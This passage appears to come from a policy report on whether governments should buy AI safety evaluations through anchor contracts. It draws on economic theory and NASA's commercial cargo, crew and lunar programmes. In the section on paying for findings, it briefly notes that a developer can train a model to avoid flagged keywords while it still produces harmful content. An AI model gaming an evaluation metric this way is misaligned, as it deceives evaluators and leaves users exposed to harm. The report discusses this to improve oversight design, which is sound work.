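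In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), a shorter and less technical paper, Kremer, Levin and Snyder recommend tying the money to capacity instead. A supplier that commits to a fifth of the target quantity can then claim only a fifth of the fund. Their formal model also includes a stricter contract, which pays the subsidy only if the supplier delivers the full quantity the buyer specified. In theory, this can get even a monopolist to supply at the efficient level. An anchor contract should therefore specify a number of evaluations per year, not just a total.

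The reward is simpler to design when nobody has invented the product yet, because the firm mainly wants to know whether the total will cover its research. Even the plain subsidy fund can work if it is large enough. But the buyer has to describe the product years before seeing it, and a firm may find a cheap way to meet the description with something useless.

Kremer and colleagues show how a promised purchase can give a firm no extra reason to do research. Suppose the firm can either pay for real research or spend nothing and produce a worthless product that fits the wording. The money is already in escrow and can be released only by buying something, so the donor and the firm both gain by approving the worthless product and sharing the fund. The firm gets the same share whether or not it did the research.

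Their remedy is a small payment from the country that will use the vaccine. Because the country has no share in the fund, it will refuse to spend even a little on a worthless vaccine, so the firm earns nothing unless it does the research. A government could copy this by having a central fund pay most of an evaluation's price while the department that needs it pays the rest from its own budget. But the remedy relies on the user being able to tell a good product from a bad one. A health ministry can find out whether vaccinated children still catch the disease, but a defence ministry that receives a clean report on an AI model may be unable to tell whether the evaluator tested it thoroughly.

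Setting the price is also difficult, because a supplier of an existing product usually knows its costs better than the buyer does. The experts advising on the pneumococcal commitment interviewed people across the industry and still could not narrow down the cost of production. A generous price gives a low-cost firm a windfall that critics may later attack, while a tight one may drive a high-cost firm away. Kremer and colleagues favour erring on the generous side when a product's benefits far exceed its cost, but that condition is more likely to hold for a childhood vaccine than for an AI evaluation of unproven quality.

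### A break-even example

Hold-up is about price, but an evaluator also has to worry about how many customers it will find. For example, a firm that must sink $20 million before it can sell anything, and then earns a margin of $1 million on each evaluation, needs 20 sales to break even. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that private customers will buy 30 evaluations and a 60% chance that they will buy none, its expected sales are 12, so it stays out of the market.

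If the government guarantees to buy ten, expected sales rise to 22, and a firm that decides by the average outcome, whatever the risk, enters. The table also shows what would happen if the government guaranteed 20. It ignores discounting (the lower value of money received later).

| Guaranteed public sales | Profit if private customers come | Profit if they do not | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
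| 0 | $10 million | −$20 million | −$8 million |
| 10 | $20 million | −$10 million | $2 million |
| 20 | $30 million | $0 | $12 million |

With ten guaranteed sales, the firm enters even though it will probably lose money. If private demand never comes, it loses $10 million and has no more orders to keep it in business. The government then has ten evaluations, which may be worth having, but has not created a lasting industry.

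Guaranteeing 20 sales would protect the firm, but the government would learn less from the firm's decision to enter. With 10 guaranteed sales, the firm enters only if it thinks the chance of private demand is at least one in three, whereas with 20 it would enter even if it expected no private customers. This is a good argument for the requirement in US space law that private capital be at risk, although donors' money is a weaker signal than investors' money.

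Competitive bidding can also undo the protection that a government contract gives a supplier. A firm that counts on 12 private sales could offer the government 20 evaluations at a margin of only $400,000 each and still expect to break even. If rivals force it down to that price and the private customers do not appear, it loses $12 million, which is more than it would have lost under the smaller contract, which covered half as many evaluations but paid the full margin.

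Ten public sales would not support two competing firms either. If two firms split all the work evenly, each can expect five public sales and six private ones, far short of the 20 it needs. The government would have to guarantee 28 sales to bring in both firms, compared with eight for one, because each has to sink its own $20 million. A modest anchor contract may therefore create a monopoly that the government would have to bargain with over any later order.

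All these figures are based on a fixed chance of private demand. Supporters of anchor contracts expect the public purchases to raise it, because early work improves the tests and gives other buyers a record to judge. If ten public evaluations raised the chance from 40% to 60%, expected sales would be 28. The firm would still lose $10 million if private customers did not buy, but that would be less likely. Whether public orders have this effect is an empirical question.

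### Paying for work whose quality the buyer cannot see

The main theoretical objection to an anchor contract is that the government may get the number of evaluations it ordered without the quality. It can count reports and check their dates, but it cannot tell from a clean report how hard the evaluator searched for problems.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which might lead teachers to put more effort into the basic skills on the test and less into curiosity or clear writing. In the model, workers divide their limited attention among tasks according to what each earns them, so a bonus for one task pulls effort away from another that is unpaid.

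Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract may have no bonus. In their example, a building contractor's job includes something essential but impossible to measure, such as attention to detail. The customer does best to pay a flat sum, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra reward, because they like it or at least do not mind it. A flat fee leaves them willing to spend that effort wherever the customer asks.

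Suppose an evaluation team works 48 weeks a year, and a careful evaluation takes 12 weeks while a superficial one takes four. At $1 million per report, the team can earn $4 million a year by being careful or $12 million by being superficial. If the contract fixes the number of reports, the team cannot earn more by rushing, but it can still cut its costs by putting fewer people on each report. If the team receives a flat annual fee and its staffing is already set, it gains nothing by rushing, so how careful it is may depend on professional pride. But a flat fee is close to push funding, and the anchor proposal was meant to pay for demonstrated results.

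Paying for findings instead of reports would create a different distortion. An evaluator paid a bonus for each flaw would look for flaws that were easy to find, and would earn nothing for correctly reporting that a model was safe. Rehse, Valet and Walter warn of a similar problem with rewards for developers. If a model scores well for avoiding certain keywords, its developer can train it to avoid those words even if it still produces harmful content in other ways.

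Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests ways to limit the damage. One is to separate the measurable work from the rest. A government could pay one contractor per unit to run standard tests and another a flat retainer to search for unexpected behaviour. Another is to restrict what else the supplier may do. When an employer cannot measure the main job well, paid work on the side becomes more tempting, so the employer should limit it more tightly. For an evaluator, the obvious side work is consulting for AI developers. The theory therefore gives the government a reason to keep the evaluator away from some of the private customers that the anchor contract is supposed to help it win.

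The objection is weaker when doing the measurable task also makes the unmeasured one easier, because rewarding the measurable task then makes more sense in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Some evaluation work might have this property, since a team that runs many routine tests learns how a model behaves and may notice things that deserve a closer look.

Reputation could also protect quality, since an evaluator that missed a serious flaw would find it harder to win work afterwards. This should work for common failures, which customers soon discover. It works less well for the rare and catastrophic failures that governments worry about most, because a careless evaluator could work for years before any of its clean reports proved wrong. A buyer can avoid this problem by checking the work directly, for instance with acceptance tests that contain planted flaws. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers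 who pay by the piece often also monitor quality closely.

### Should the government do the work itself?

If quality is so hard to buy, the government could employ the evaluators itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that poor measurement favours employment over independent contracting. They cite research on companies that sell electronic components, in which difficulty in measuring individual salespeople's results best predicted whether a company used its own sales staff instead of outside agents.

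Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, applied similar reasoning to public services. In their model, a manager can look for ways to cut costs, which tend to reduce quality, and for ways to improve quality. The contract is too vague to rule out either. A private contractor can adopt a cost-cutting idea without asking anyone, while a public employee needs the government's approval.

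Suppose an evaluator thinks of replacing some expert testers with an automated script, which would save $200,000 but make the evaluation worth $150,000 less. A contractor with a fixed-price contract keeps the whole $200,000, although society gains only $50,000. A public employee would have to negotiate over the $50,000 and would get at most half of it. The contractor therefore puts too much effort into finding such savings, and the employee too little. Contractors also have at least as strong a reason to improve quality as employees do, because they can ask for more money and the government cannot keep using the idea if it replaces them.

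In this model, private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues conclude that contracting out is better when cost-cutting does little harm to quality, as in refuse collection. In-house provision is better when the harm nearly cancels the saving and there is either little scope for improving quality or little difference between public and private incentives to improve it. They place prisons in this second category. At one American detention centre, the contract specified what kinds of workers the company had to hire, yet the company was able to hire guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. Hart and colleagues admit that there was no systematic evidence on the quality of private prisons, so the example only illustrates their theory.

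The US accreditation standards for prisons mostly required prisons to have written rules, regardless of what the rules said or what actually happened there. AI safety frameworks may have the same weakness. An evaluation contract could easily have it too if it only requires a documented method and a final report, because a careless evaluator can supply both.

AI evaluation resembles prisons in that cost-cutting can do serious harm. It also resembles weapons procurement, where Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers, because better methods are badly needed. But a weapons buyer can write performance requirements into the contract and test the weapon against them, which a buyer of evaluations cannot do.

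Competition could strengthen the case for private firms, but only if whoever chooses the supplier wants good work. Hart and colleagues are optimistic about schools, because parents can take their children elsewhere. They are much less optimistic about letting prisoners choose their prisons, since prisons might then compete by tolerating drugs or making it easy to escape. A developer choosing its own evaluator has a similar but weaker motive to prefer a lenient one. A government that chooses the evaluator avoids this problem, though it still needs to recognise good work.

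Evaluation needs also change quickly, which favours in-house staff. Hart and colleagues argue that a government should not contract out its foreign policy, because it would have to renegotiate whenever events led it to change policy, and the contractor could charge heavily each time. This is hold-up in reverse, with the supplier exploiting the buyer. A government that had ordered forty evaluations of chatbots might decide after ten that it needed to test teams of AI agents instead. It could reassign its own employees right away, but it would have to pay a contractor to change the plan.

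Hart and colleagues assume that public managers have weaker incentives than private ones because the government can replace them more easily. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* offers another explanation, that governments are more willing to cover public managers' overspending. If that is right, private ownership may not help much when a government depends on a single evaluator, because a private evaluator could also expect the government to rescue it.

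### Five laboratories

Khan (2026) makes the most direct case for in-house testing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The commentary responds to OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework in which the US government would certify private assessors, as it already does for cloud computing services through a programme called FedRAMP. Khan argues that such schemes make sense when there are too many assessments for a government to handle, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. At that scale, government-run assessment could be faster to set up, easier to keep independent, and closer to the classified information that some tests need.

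The break-even example supports Khan's point about scale. If five laboratories each released four models a year that needed a full evaluation, any competing firms would have to share 20 evaluations a year. A government with a testing team has also already paid much of the starting cost. Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that CAISI, the US government's testing office, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. A new private supplier would have to match that experience before it saved the government any time.

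Khan accepts, however, that new model versions and systems used only inside companies could multiply the volume of work, and calls a mix of public and private assessors reasonable. Khan also limits the argument to frontier testing, leaving the potentially larger market for everyday reliability tests to private firms.

Staffing could limit how fast the government moves. Khan reads the draft House bill as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, but expert staff would be the hardest thing to secure with that money because AI companies can pay them more. Many of the best candidates would come from those companies and might later return, so Khan wants conflict-of-interest rules. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) also argues that CAISI needs more capacity. Private evaluators compete for the same people but can set their own salaries.

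Khan's argument about independence is less persuasive against an anchor contract than against OpenAI's proposal, its original target. OpenAI wanted developers to hire their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Under an anchor contract the government pays the evaluator, so that conflict disappears for as long as the public money lasts. It could return once the evaluator starts looking for private customers.

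Government testers also have to be independent of politicians. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, reported that technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government was disclosing. A secret evaluation may help the government, but a hospital or an insurer cannot rely on it. An outside firm could be better protected from political pressure if its contract gave it the right to publish and compensation for cancellation. Without those terms, a government that was the firm's main customer could silence it almost as easily as it could silence government staff.

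Some proposals divide the work between public and private testers. Scale AI, which sells evaluations and so has a commercial interest, wants the government to name the risks and outside firms to build and run the tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists four possible sources of new evaluations: the government itself, the government working with contractors, outside groups funded by grants, and AI companies. It also gives nine criteria for choosing among developers.

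Economic theory suggests dividing the work by how well the government can specify and check it. Standard tests with repeatable results are good candidates for an anchor contract. Open-ended searches for dangerous behaviour, and anything that relies on secret intelligence, are better done in-house unless the government finds a way to measure their quality. Even a government that buys most of its evaluations would need some expert testers of its own. At the detention centre with the warehouse guards, the immigration service did not enforce its contract, even though it had officers on site and the company was breaking the terms.

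## NASA's cargo programme: the case that worked

The strongest precedent for an anchor contract is NASA's programme to get private companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA first paid the companies for reaching milestones and then promised to buy deliveries.

NASA planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010. GAO's *Commercial Partners Are Making Progress, but Face Aggressive Schedules* (2009) estimated that this would leave the International Space Station about 40 tonnes short of supplies between 2010 and 2015, even with European, Japanese and Russian vehicles flying. In 2005 NASA's new administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside a fixed $500 million to help companies develop cargo vehicles. The resulting programme, Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), ran from 2006 to 2013, by which time SpaceX and Orbital Sciences had both delivered cargo to the station.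 The most detailed account is Hackler's *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (2014). It is NASA's own history and relies on interviews with participants, so it is sympathetic to them.

### Choosing companies as an investor would

In January 2006, NASA asked companies to propose ways to carry 8,400 kilograms of cargo a year to low Earth orbit, and let them choose the size of the vehicle, the number of flights and the launch site. NASA didn't need to dictate methods because a successful delivery would show that the method worked. A buyer of AI evaluations has no comparable proof that an evaluation worked, so it has to care about how the evaluation is done.

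Twenty companies replied. The $500 million was far too little to develop two complete systems, so the companies had to find the rest of the money. NASA hired a venture capitalist, Alan Marty, who told its engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered even more than its technical ability. SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded in 2002, was the clear first choice. NASA's advisers split evenly over second place between SpaceDev, which had the better business case, and Rocketplane Kistler, which had the better technical plan but weak finances. NASA chose Rocketplane Kistler. In August 2006 NASA signed agreements worth up to $278 million with SpaceX and $207 million with Rocketplane Kistler.

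NASA used Space Act Agreements instead of ordinary procurement contracts. It could do this because its official purpose was to stimulate an industry, not to buy anything for itself. GAO accepted this reasoning when Rocketplane Kistler later challenged it. The drawback was that NASA needed a separate procurement contract before it could promise to buy any deliveries.

The agreements were generous to the companies, which owned their vehicles and kept most of their intellectual property. While the work went on, NASA's *Space Act Agreement* (2006) with SpaceX let the agency use the company's new technical data only to judge its performance. If SpaceX completed every milestone, NASA would wait until the end of 2020 before using its licence to any new inventions. NASA gave up the usual right to cancel for its own convenience, although it could still end the agreement if Congress did not provide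 the money.

NASA also agreed not to publish any results without SpaceX's written permission. This term may suit a rocket company protecting its designs, but it would be a bad one to copy in a contract for AI evaluations, because other people need to see the results.

### What the milestones paid for

The SpaceX agreement gave each milestone a date, a price and a condition for passing. These were the first six:

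| Milestone | Due | Payment | What SpaceX had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project management plan | September 2006 | $23.1 million | Present its plan and answer NASA's questions |
| Requirements review, first flight | November 2006 | $5.0 million | Complete the review |
| Preliminary design review, first flight | January 2007 | $18.1 million | Complete the review |
| First financing round | March 2007 | $10.0 million | Finish the paperwork and show the money on a bank statement |
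| Requirements review, second flight | March 2007 | $31.1 million | Complete the review |
| Critical design review, first flight | August 2007 | $8.1 million | Complete the review and draft its launch licence documents |

Together, these six payments were worth $95.5 million, a third of the original agreement, and SpaceX could earn all of it without flying anything. The largest was for a review of requirements. The first was for little more than a meeting, and NASA promised to decide within five days whether SpaceX had passed and to pay within 15. The early part of the schedule therefore worked much like push funding. A company that has to hire engineers before it can fly anything needs money early, but providing it early exposes the government to more risk than the phrase "payment for results" suggests.

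The later milestones included engine tests and demonstration flights, which were harder to pass without a working vehicle. In May 2012 SpaceX's Dragon capsule carried about 460 kilograms of cargo to the station, completing the last of the company's 40 milestones. NASA had added 18 of those in 2011.

Some of the acceptance tests were objective, such as the bank statement and the arrival at the station, but the design reviews took more judgement. Hackler reports that NASA's reviewers could raise up to 600 points in a single review, and that staff screened these points before passing them to the company. If NASA and the company disagreed about whether a milestone was complete, a senior NASA official made the final decision.

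The programme office had at most 14 civil servants, but it could call on more than 100 specialists from across NASA, who advised the companies as well as checking their work. An AI department with 14 officials and no such specialists could copy NASA's agreement and still be unable to tell whether an evaluator had passed.

An AI assurance programme could copy the early milestones fairly easily, by paying an evaluator for presenting a plan, raising private money or building a secure testing facility. The last milestone, cargo arriving at the station, is harder to copy. The nearest equivalent is probably finding planted flaws, like those in the Jane Street contest, but this tests only part of what a buyer needs.

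### Why NASA dropped Rocketplane Kistler

Rocketplane Kistler had a team of Apollo and Shuttle veterans and an advanced design for a reusable rocket. But its predecessor, Kistler Aerospace, had filed for bankruptcy protection in 2003, unable to pay debts of more than $600 million. NASA put financing milestones early in the agreement so that it could withdraw before spending much.

The company passed its first technical reviews and raised its first $40 million about a month late. Its bankers then advised it to raise the rest all at once. NASA agreed to replace two later financing milestones, worth $376 million in private money, with a single target of $500 million by May 2007. NASA later extended the deadline to July, but the company had raised only $300 million by then. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007, having paid $32.1 million, less than a sixth of what it could have paid in total.

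Four days later NASA opened a new competition for the remaining $170 million, and signed an agreement with Orbital in February 2008. Orbital had been building satellites and small rockets since the 1980s and could pay its share from its own funds, which was a large part of its appeal to NASA. Milestone payments had limited NASA's loss, and NASA had replaced the failed supplier within four months.

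Rocketplane Kistler blamed its failure mainly on the lack of a guaranteed contract for deliveries. Investors could see that NASA might help pay for the rocket and then never use it. In April 2007, NASA announced a $719 million extension of its contract with Russia for carrying crew and cargo. That summer, the space station's managers indicated they planned to commit to only three commercial deliveries.

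The company had an interest in blaming NASA, and there were other causes. The American mortgage crisis was starting to worry investors, and the company's largest prospective backer was a Canadian pension fund, which NASA thought could not legally hold a controlling position. SpaceX did raise money at first without a guaranteed delivery contract, although it had a wealthy founder. The lack of a guarantee probably hurt the company more than it hurt SpaceX, because the company had a greater need for outside investors.

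NASA also signed unfunded agreements with five of the losing bidders, which gave them access to its experts. GAO found in 2009 that these companies had either ended their agreements or made limited progress, partly because they struggled to attract investors. NASA had already judged their proposals weaker, so this is not a fair comparison of advice with funding. But it suggests that official recognition without orders, such as the approval that the US government gave Scale AI, may not be enough to build a supplier.

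Milestone payments on their own therefore favour companies that already have money. In AI assurance, they might favour large data companies and the evaluators with the richest donors, unless the government also promised to buy something.

### Which contract was the anchor?

In December 2008 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with SpaceX for 12 deliveries, for a total of $1.6 billion, and with Orbital for eight, for $1.9 billion. These were ordinary procurement contracts, legally separate from the development agreements. GAO notes that NASA originally planned to buy deliveries only after a company had demonstrated them. But when it signed, neither company had flown to the station, and Orbital's design was still preliminary.

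The resupply contracts made NASA an anchor customer. They were worth almost eight times as much as the two companies' original development agreements, which totalled $448 million, and only they guaranteed any sales. NASA also paid the companies under these contracts before deliveries started. *Commercial Cargo* (2013), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, reported that by the end of September 2012 SpaceX had received $462 million under its resupply contract and $396 million for development. Orbital had received $633 million for resupply and about $277 million for development, and it had not yet flown its demonstration mission.

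However, the contracts cannot explain why the companies started developing their rockets. SpaceX was already developing the Falcon 9 in 2006. Orbital started developing its new rocket, later called Antares, with its own money in spring 2007, before it had any agreement with NASA under the programme. The companies may still have been counting on later orders. NASA let bidders choose where to demonstrate their vehicles, and Hackler says most proposed the space station to improve their chances of winning a delivery contract.

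The development agreements also showed NASA which companies could perform before it signed delivery contracts. If NASA had signed those contracts in 2006, one of them might well have gone to Rocketplane Kistler. By waiting until late 2008, it avoided that mistake but left the company without the guarantee its investors wanted. A government buying AI evaluations could reduce this problem by announcing at the start how many it will buy and choosing suppliers only after they have passed some milestones. Investors would then know that orders were coming, though not which companies would win them.

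NASA's orders kept growing. NASA's Office of Inspector General reported in a 2018 audit that the first round of contracts had expanded from 20 missions to 31, worth $5.9 billion. The second round added a third supplier, Sierra Nevada, and could be worth up to $14 billion. Suppliers want repeat orders like these, but the orders also mean that NASA was still the main customer for deliveries to the station a decade after the first contracts.

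### Who paid for development

Published totals for the programme differ because they count different things. The budget started at $500 million, and Congress added $300 million in 2011. NASA OIG gives actual spending from 2006 to 2012 as $743 million. This is roughly what the separate payments add up to:

| Recipient | NASA's development spending to 2012 |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | $396 million |
| Orbital | $277 million |
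| Rocketplane Kistler | $32 million |
| Remainder, probably running costs | $38 million |

The remainder, about 5% of the total, matches the share that Hackler says NASA kept for managing the programme after Orbital joined. Hackler quotes the programme's manager as saying that traditional NASA programmes may spend 10% to 15% on overheads.

*An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, a 2017 study by NASA cost analyst Zapata, puts NASA's development spending higher, at $971 million. Most of the difference is inflation, because Zapata converts everything to 2017 dollars. The study also attributes $350 million to Orbital before inflation, although Orbital's agreement was worth $288 million. The study presumably includes support outside the agreement.

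SpaceX contributed about $454 million and Orbital about $590 million. This private money covered 60% of the two companies' development costs, if NASA's share is counted as the value of its agreements. The private share falls to 56% with Zapata's higher figure for Orbital and the $75 million that the state of Virginia contributed.

Some of this "private" money may have come from governments. SpaceX told NASA in 2006 that advance payments from launch customers had become a significant source of funds, and those customers included the US Air Force and foreign governments. An anchor contract that requires private capital as a sign of real demand would therefore need to define what counts as private, because an evaluator could otherwise meet the requirement with money from another public agency.

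### Was it cheaper?

The best-known evidence is a 2010 NASA comparison quoted by Zapata. SpaceX had spent about $300 million developing Falcon 9 and $90 million on Falcon 1, an earlier rocket that contributed to it. NASA verified the $390 million total. Using the NASA–Air Force Cost Model for space projects, it then estimated that Falcon 9 would have cost the agency $4.0 billion with a traditional approach and $1.7 billion with assumptions closer to commercial practice.

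SpaceX therefore spent less than a quarter of even the lower estimate. The gap is large, but its size is very uncertain, because changing the assumptions about how NASA would run the project lowered the estimate by $2.3 billion, almost six times what SpaceX spent. Falcon 9 was not also built the traditional way, so there is no actual cost to check the estimates against.

The comparison also leaves out the Dragon capsule. Zapata estimates that development cost about $360 million for Falcon 9 and $660 million for Dragon, in 2017 dollars, so the widely cited Falcon 9 figure covers only about a third of what SpaceX and NASA spent developing the complete system.

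Zapata's own comparison is more useful to a buyer because it covers the cost of deliveries. It divides NASA's cost per flight by the cargo that actually arrived, and counts failed launches as flights that delivered nothing. In 2017 dollars, the results up to June 2017 were:

| Vehicle | NASA's cost per flight | Average cargo delivered | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $168 million | 1,889 kg | $89,000 |
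| Orbital | $299 million | 2,215 kg | $135,000 |
| Space Shuttle | – | – | $272,000 |

These figures leave out the cost of developing the new vehicles. Spreading NASA's $971 million over the 40,000 kilograms that the two companies originally had to deliver would add about $24,000 per kilogram. Both vehicles would still be much cheaper than the Shuttle. But the Shuttle also carried astronauts, so its cost per kilogram depends on how much of each flight an analyst charges to cargo. And because the Shuttle was expensive, the comparison does not show that the two vehicles cost less than a new cargo vehicle NASA might have commissioned in the usual way.

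It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from the contracts. NASA said in 2010 that it could not determine exactly why Falcon 9 had cost so much less than the model's estimates. SpaceX made many of its own parts, used ordinary commercial components where it could, and had only about 180 full-time staff when it applied to the programme. The contract allowed those choices but did not require them. Orbital worked under the same kind of agreement, but its deliveries cost about 50% more per kilogram than SpaceX's. The choice of company seems to have mattered a lot, so a government hiring AI evaluators should not expect a fixed price alone to produce similar savings.

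### Delays, extra money and early payments

Both companies were late. SpaceX finished its demonstrations in May 2012 instead of September 2009, and Orbital's demonstration slipped from December 2010 to September 2013. Because the agreements were fixed-price, NASA did not have to pay for the delays directly, but it had come to depend on the new vehicles. GAO calculated in 2009 that these vehicles would carry almost half of the station's dry cargo between 2010 and 2015.

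That dependence weakened the fixed price. When Congress provided the extra $300 million, NASA added $118 million of new milestones to each company's agreement, mostly for more testing. This raised the value of SpaceX's agreement by 42% and Orbital's by 69%. The tests reduced the risk of failure, but SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had proposed several of them in 2006 and that negotiators had removed them because NASA could not afford them. So part of the increase paid for work that the original price had left out. A government that relied on one or two AI evaluators could also feel obliged to raise a fixed price.

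In 2013, the Inspector General mainly criticised NASA for paying Orbital too early. Each delivery had ten payment milestones, and the first seven, worth 70% of the price, were for building the vehicle. Orbital's development fell behind, but NASA was slow to adjust the payments. The company started building vehicles for its first six deliveries an average of 41 months before they were due to fly, compared with the standard 24 to 30. The auditors questioned about $150 million that NASA had paid towards the fourth and fifth deliveries before Orbital had shown that it could complete one.

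NASA replied that running short of supplies was a bigger danger than losing money, and that it wanted a second company healthy enough to compete. It also argued that it could recover the payments if Orbital defaulted, though the auditors doubted that this would be easy. Orbital completed its demonstration a few months later, but NASA could not have known that it would when it made the payments.

Deliveries could also fail after NASA had paid for most of the work. Orbital's third resupply mission crashed near its launch pad in October 2014, destroying $51 million of NASA cargo, and a SpaceX mission failed the following June, according to SpaceRef's *NASA’s Response to SpaceX’s June 2015 Launch Failure*. Zapata notes that NASA paid only slightly less than full price for a failed launch. The agency had chosen two suppliers so that one could cover for the other, but both failed within eight months.

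The equivalent safeguard for AI evaluations would be to withhold a large part of each payment until the government had checked the work. A small evaluator might then need a loan to pay its staff while it waited. NASA's team dealt with this problem during development by paying the companies within three days of approving a milestone, which would cost little to copy.

### The market that was already there

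Demand for rockets existed before NASA's cargo programme. When SpaceX signed its agreement in 2006, it already had ten launches under contract, including two commercial launches of Falcon 9. Orbital had been selling satellites and launches for more than two decades. In 2013 its chief executive said NASA provided about 40% of its revenue.

Few private customers needed deliveries to a space station, but many needed satellites in orbit, and the same rockets could carry both. Similarly, an AI evaluator might be able to use the staff and software from its government tests for catastrophic risks to run everyday reliability tests for companies, even if those companies would never pay for the government's tests. An anchor contract would then do more to build an industry if it paid for skills and equipment with other uses.

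But private customers in the launch market also pushed companies to do good work, because a satellite owner who picks a bad rocket may lose the satellite. No contract can create that pressure in AI assurance, where a developer that picks a lenient evaluator may get a better report.

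## NASA's later programmes: where the same approach struggled

NASA tried to repeat the success of its cargo programme with flights for astronauts, deliveries to the Moon, spacesuits and replacements for the International Space Station. Each time it offered fixed payments and let companies own what they built. The results were more mixed, partly because these products had fewer customers besides NASA and some needed technology that was not ready.

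| Programme | Type of agreement | Price at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronaut flights (2014) | Fixed-price contracts | $4.2 billion for Boeing, $2.6 billion for SpaceX | SpaceX has carried astronauts since 2020, but NASA has not yet certified Boeing's vehicle |
| Lunar deliveries (2018) | Fixed-price orders, for which a pool of companies competes | At most $2.6 billion in total | One of the first four landers fully succeeded |
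| Space stations (2021) | Space Act Agreements for design, with purchases to follow | $416 million for three designs | One company dropped out, and NASA revised its plans in 2025 and 2026 |
| Spacesuits (2022) | Fixed-price orders from two companies | At most $3.5 billion in total | One company withdrew in 2024 |

The totals for the lunar and spacesuit contracts are the most NASA may order, and NASA has not promised to order that much. The companies holding those contracts therefore had weaker guarantees than the companies that delivered cargo.

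### Astronaut flights

Boeing and SpaceX agreed in 2014 to have crew vehicles ready by 2017. SpaceX was three years late, but it had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Boeing, whose contract was worth about 60% more, has carried astronauts once, on a test flight in June 2024. Its Starliner capsule had such serious thruster problems that NASA brought it back empty. The two astronauts, who had expected to spend about eight days on the station, stayed for nine months and came home in a SpaceX capsule. Starliner is unlikely to be certified before 2027.

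Boeing has had to pay most of the extra cost. The extra cost had reached about $2 billion by February 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Still No Date for Starliner's Next Flight*. That is almost half the original price, and under a cost-plus contract the government would have paid most of it.

The fixed price did not protect NASA from all financial risk. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, put the cost of the test flight's problems at about $200 million. NASA also spent $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights to replace Starliner's. NASA OIG questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing because NASA had authorised further flights that might never happen. Auditors had made a similar complaint about early payments for Orbital's cargo deliveries.

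SpaceX and Boeing both had fixed-price contracts, so the type of contract cannot explain why SpaceX succeeded and Boeing did not. Boeing's technology was less mature. SpaceX had been flying cargo to the station in an earlier capsule since 2012, while Boeing was starting with a new one. NASA's Office of Inspector General concluded that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience and was using components that had flown before. NASA therefore accepted unrealistic schedules. A department hiring AI evaluators could make the same mistake with a well-known auditing firm whose experience is in other kinds of work.

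### What NASA missed

NASA released an independent investigation of the Starliner test flight in February 2026 and classed it as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The Space Review's *We failed them* recounts that five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station, and that it could not dock until some were working again. Another thruster failed while the empty capsule was returning to Earth, which left no backup for part of its steering, so one more failure would have killed anyone on board. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA had accepted the risk without solving the overheating problem that caused the failures.

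The investigators identified three root causes, all of them organisational:

- NASA's hands-off approach at the start of the programme left it knowing too little about the vehicle.
- Boeing did not integrate the parts of its design properly, and it relied on subcontractors without supervising them enough, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).
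- NASA wanted two successful suppliers so much that it accepted more risk.

The contract contributed to NASA's hands-off approach by giving the agency only limited rights to Boeing's data. But NASA OIG found that the agency had not used even its right to see data from flight simulator training, so it never fully analysed the failures in the simulations. A hands-off buyer depends on the supplier's own standards, which vary, and the same programme also produced SpaceX's successful vehicle. A government buying AI evaluations would need to obtain a contractual right to see the raw test records and to use that right.

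The third cause is awkward for an anchor customer, because the purpose of the policy is to create suppliers. Witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew. Some felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. An official responsible for building an AI assurance industry might similarly accept a weak evaluation to keep a struggling evaluator in business. One protection would be for somebody outside the programme to decide whether the work is good enough. Still, having two suppliers helped on the same flight, because the astronauts had another vehicle to come home in.

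Repeated delays added to the strain. In the five years before the test flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. AI evaluators could face similar pressure if they must finish before a model's release and the release date keeps moving.

### Lunar deliveries

Under Commercial Lunar Payload Services (CLPS), NASA pays companies to land its instruments on the Moon. NASA accepted from the start that some landers would fail. Astrobotic's lander lost its propellant in January 2024 and never reached the surface. Intuitive Machines landed the next month, but its lander tipped over. The company's second lander also ended up on its side, in March 2025. Firefly Aerospace had landed upright four days before that, and it completed its mission.

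NASA paid roughly $100 million for each of the first three missions, so it could tolerate losing one. This model is attractive for AI evaluations, which are also fairly small and frequent, although a failed evaluation is harder to spot than a failed landing.

Kim and Mangiuca's *Perfecting Public-Private Partnerships* (2026) describes the programme's delays and extra costs in detail. They wrote it for the Commercial Space Federation, the industry's trade association, and interviewed its members, so it probably reflects suppliers' interests. But its account of CLPS relies heavily on a 2024 audit by NASA's inspector general.

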